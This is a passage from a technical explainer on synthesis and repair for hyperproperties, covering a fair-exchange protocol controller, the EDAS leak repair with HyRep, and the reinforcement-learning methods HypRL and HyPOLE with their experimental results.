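| 2 | Wait until A sends T the NRO | Wait until A sends T the NRO | Send B the NRO |
| 3 | Send B the message | Send B the message | Send A the NRR |
| 4 | Wait until B sends T the NRR | Send B the NRO | |
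| 5 | Send B the NRO | Wait until B sends T the NRR | |
| 6 | Send A the NRR | Send A the NRR | |

The incorrect version is unfair to A, because B can take the NRO at step 4 and leave without sending the NRR. The correct version holds the NRO back until it has the NRR. (Because the number of rounds is fixed, it must also not begin step 5 unless a round remains for step 6.)

The strange version satisfies the formula, but nobody could build it. It reacts to a message that A sent directly to B, which T never saw, and then sends out evidence it never received. This happens because the controller removes transitions at individual states of the tree, and each state records everything that has happened, including private messages between A and B. The players in HyperATL* likewise see the whole state.

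To exclude this solution, Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner add a consistency condition:

∀π. ∀π′. G (⋀ (o_π ↔ o_π′)) → G (⋀ (a_π ↔ a_π′))

Here o ranges over the actions that send something to T, and a ranges over T's own actions. If T receives the same messages at the same times in two runs, it must act the same way in both. The strange version fails this requirement because T acts differently when A sends B the message than when A does nothing, although T receives nothing in either run.

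Without the condition, the formula has one universal quantifier after an existential one, and synthesis on trees is L-complete. The condition adds a second universal quantifier, which makes the problem harder by putting it in the NP-complete class. The tree is also large, with almost 13 million branches, because each round multiplies the number of branches by 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 and the correct exchange takes four rounds.

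A controller for a stop button likewise needs a consistency condition, or it may halt the agent in response to a press that the channel dropped.

### Repairing programs

Program repair is controller synthesis without an adversary. *Program Repair for Hyperproperties* (Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner, 2019) treats every transition as removable but forbids dead ends. For one universal quantifier followed by existential ones, repair has the same complexity as controller synthesis on all three kinds of system. Formulas with only universal quantifiers are easier to repair on trees, where the problem is L-complete, and on acyclic systems, where it is NL-complete. As with satisfiability, the algorithm only has to find one suitable run, and it can then delete the rest. A controller can't do this when uncontrollable transitions keep other runs in the plant.

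Their example is a leak in the conference system EDAS. Before the official notification, the system showed authors that their paper was "pending", but also whether it had a place in a session. Only accepted papers had one, so authors could work out the decision. The repair replaces the condition for displaying a session with a gap, which it treats as a nondeterministic choice. Filling the gap with "the paper has a session" restores the leak, and also requiring that notifications are out removes it.

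A system reduced to a single run is rarely useful, however. *Syntax-Guided Automated Program Repair for Hyperproperties* (Beutner, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in HyRep, a tool that replaces expressions in a program instead of deleting transitions. The user marks the lines to change, HyRep derives a formula for each path through the program, and a solver looks for new expressions that satisfy the requirement. On a version of the EDAS example, HyRep's first repair treated every paper as rejected, so the program leaked nothing but never showed anyone a session.

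One remedy is to allow changes only to executions that take part in a violation. Beutner and colleagues can define this restriction for universal formulas, where a violation consists of particular executions. The restriction has no clear meaning when the formula contains an existential quantifier, because the problem may then be that an execution is missing.

HyRep therefore improves its repairs step by step. Each new repair must preserve all the original behaviour that the previous one preserved, and more. This works for any order of quantifiers. In the EDAS example, the second repair changed the decision only before the review process had ended, and the third only if the paper had also been accepted. The whole search took 2.5 seconds. But HyRep can handle only small programs. In a test designed to require ever longer expressions, it took 89.8 seconds with six inputs and exceeded the two-minute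 limit with seven.

### Learning policies from a formula

All these methods need a complete model of the system. *HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) uses reinforcement learning when the transition probabilities are unknown. Each quantified run belongs to a different agent, and the aim is to find policies that maximize the probability of satisfying the formula.

One example has a firefighter and a medic on a grid. For every run of the firefighter, there must be a run of the medic such that the firefighter reaches all the fires, the medic reaches all the victims, the two stay within two cells of each other, and the medic enters a burning cell only after the firefighter has been there.

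HypRL replaces the existential quantifier with a Skolem function, which maps each given run to a witness. The medic's policy serves as this function. At each step, it determines the medic's next move based on the firefighter's run so far. Like the verifier in the game for checking for-all-exists formulas, it has no access to the rest of the given run.

To train the policies, HypRL turns the formula into a reward. The condition "distance less than 3" has the value 3 minus the distance, which is positive when the condition holds and grows as the agents move closer. "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over all steps, and "eventually" takes the largest. Standard learning algorithms then maximize this reward.

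On a 3 × 3 grid, the learned policies took 143.6 steps on average to save the victims, compared with 787 for policies trained on a hand-written reward. On a 5 × 5 grid, the learned policies took about 8,060 steps, and no policy trained on the hand-written reward succeeded within 10,000 steps.

Hsu and colleagues also tested two agents that had to reach separate goals without colliding. They compared HypRL with ordinary learning and with a shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions. The table gives average steps and collisions on four maps after 1,000 training episodes.

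| Map | Ordinary: steps | Ordinary: collisions | Shield: steps | Shield: collisions | HypRL: steps | HypRL: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 28.0 | 0.19 | 17.4 | 0 | 7.6 | 0.25 |
| Pentagon | 36.5 | 0.28 | 75.2 | 0 | 11.9 | 0.53 |
| SUNY | 12.0 | 0.01 | 11.5 | 0 | 12.5 | 0 |
| MIT | 41.3 | 0.20 | 33.5 | 0 | 23.2 | 0 |

HypRL was the fastest on three maps, but on two of them its agents collided at least as often as with ordinary learning, even though the formula forbids collisions. A high reward makes violations less likely but doesn't rule them out, so HypRL cannot replace a controller that satisfies the formula by construction.

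The quantifiers also mean something different here. The firefighter's policy is trained to help satisfy the formula, so "for every run" covers only the runs of a cooperative partner. The witness run is what another agent does in the same episode, not what the first agent would have done in other circumstances, so this kind of learning does not directly teach an agent that it should have stopped if asked.

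HypRL assumes that every agent can see the whole environment. *HyPOLE* (Rafieioskouei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. An agent with an existentially quantified run can no longer see the runs it has to match, so a neural network predicts them from the agent's own observations. The network learns from full information during training. The proof that the policies are optimal assumes that the network's predictions are accurate.

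A small firefighting example shows the effect of the existential quantifier. The firefighter and the medic each have two possible runs, and one of the medic's runs matches both of the firefighter's, so the for-all-exists requirement holds with probability 1. If every run of the medic had to match every run of the firefighter, the probability would be 0.75. In experiments with the strategy game StarCraft II, Rafieioskouei and colleagues changed the quantifier for a medical unit from universal to existential, and the team won more often. In a firefighting test, the same change reduced the training needed from about 800,000 steps to 500,000.

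On one of the hardest StarCraft maps, a formula specifying that the agents defend a narrow passage raised the win rate from under 5% to about 60%. The formula used only universal quantifiers, so the gain came from the tactic it described. The results depended heavily on such details. When the researchers removed the part of another formula that encouraged agents to shoot at enemies, the team won almost no games.
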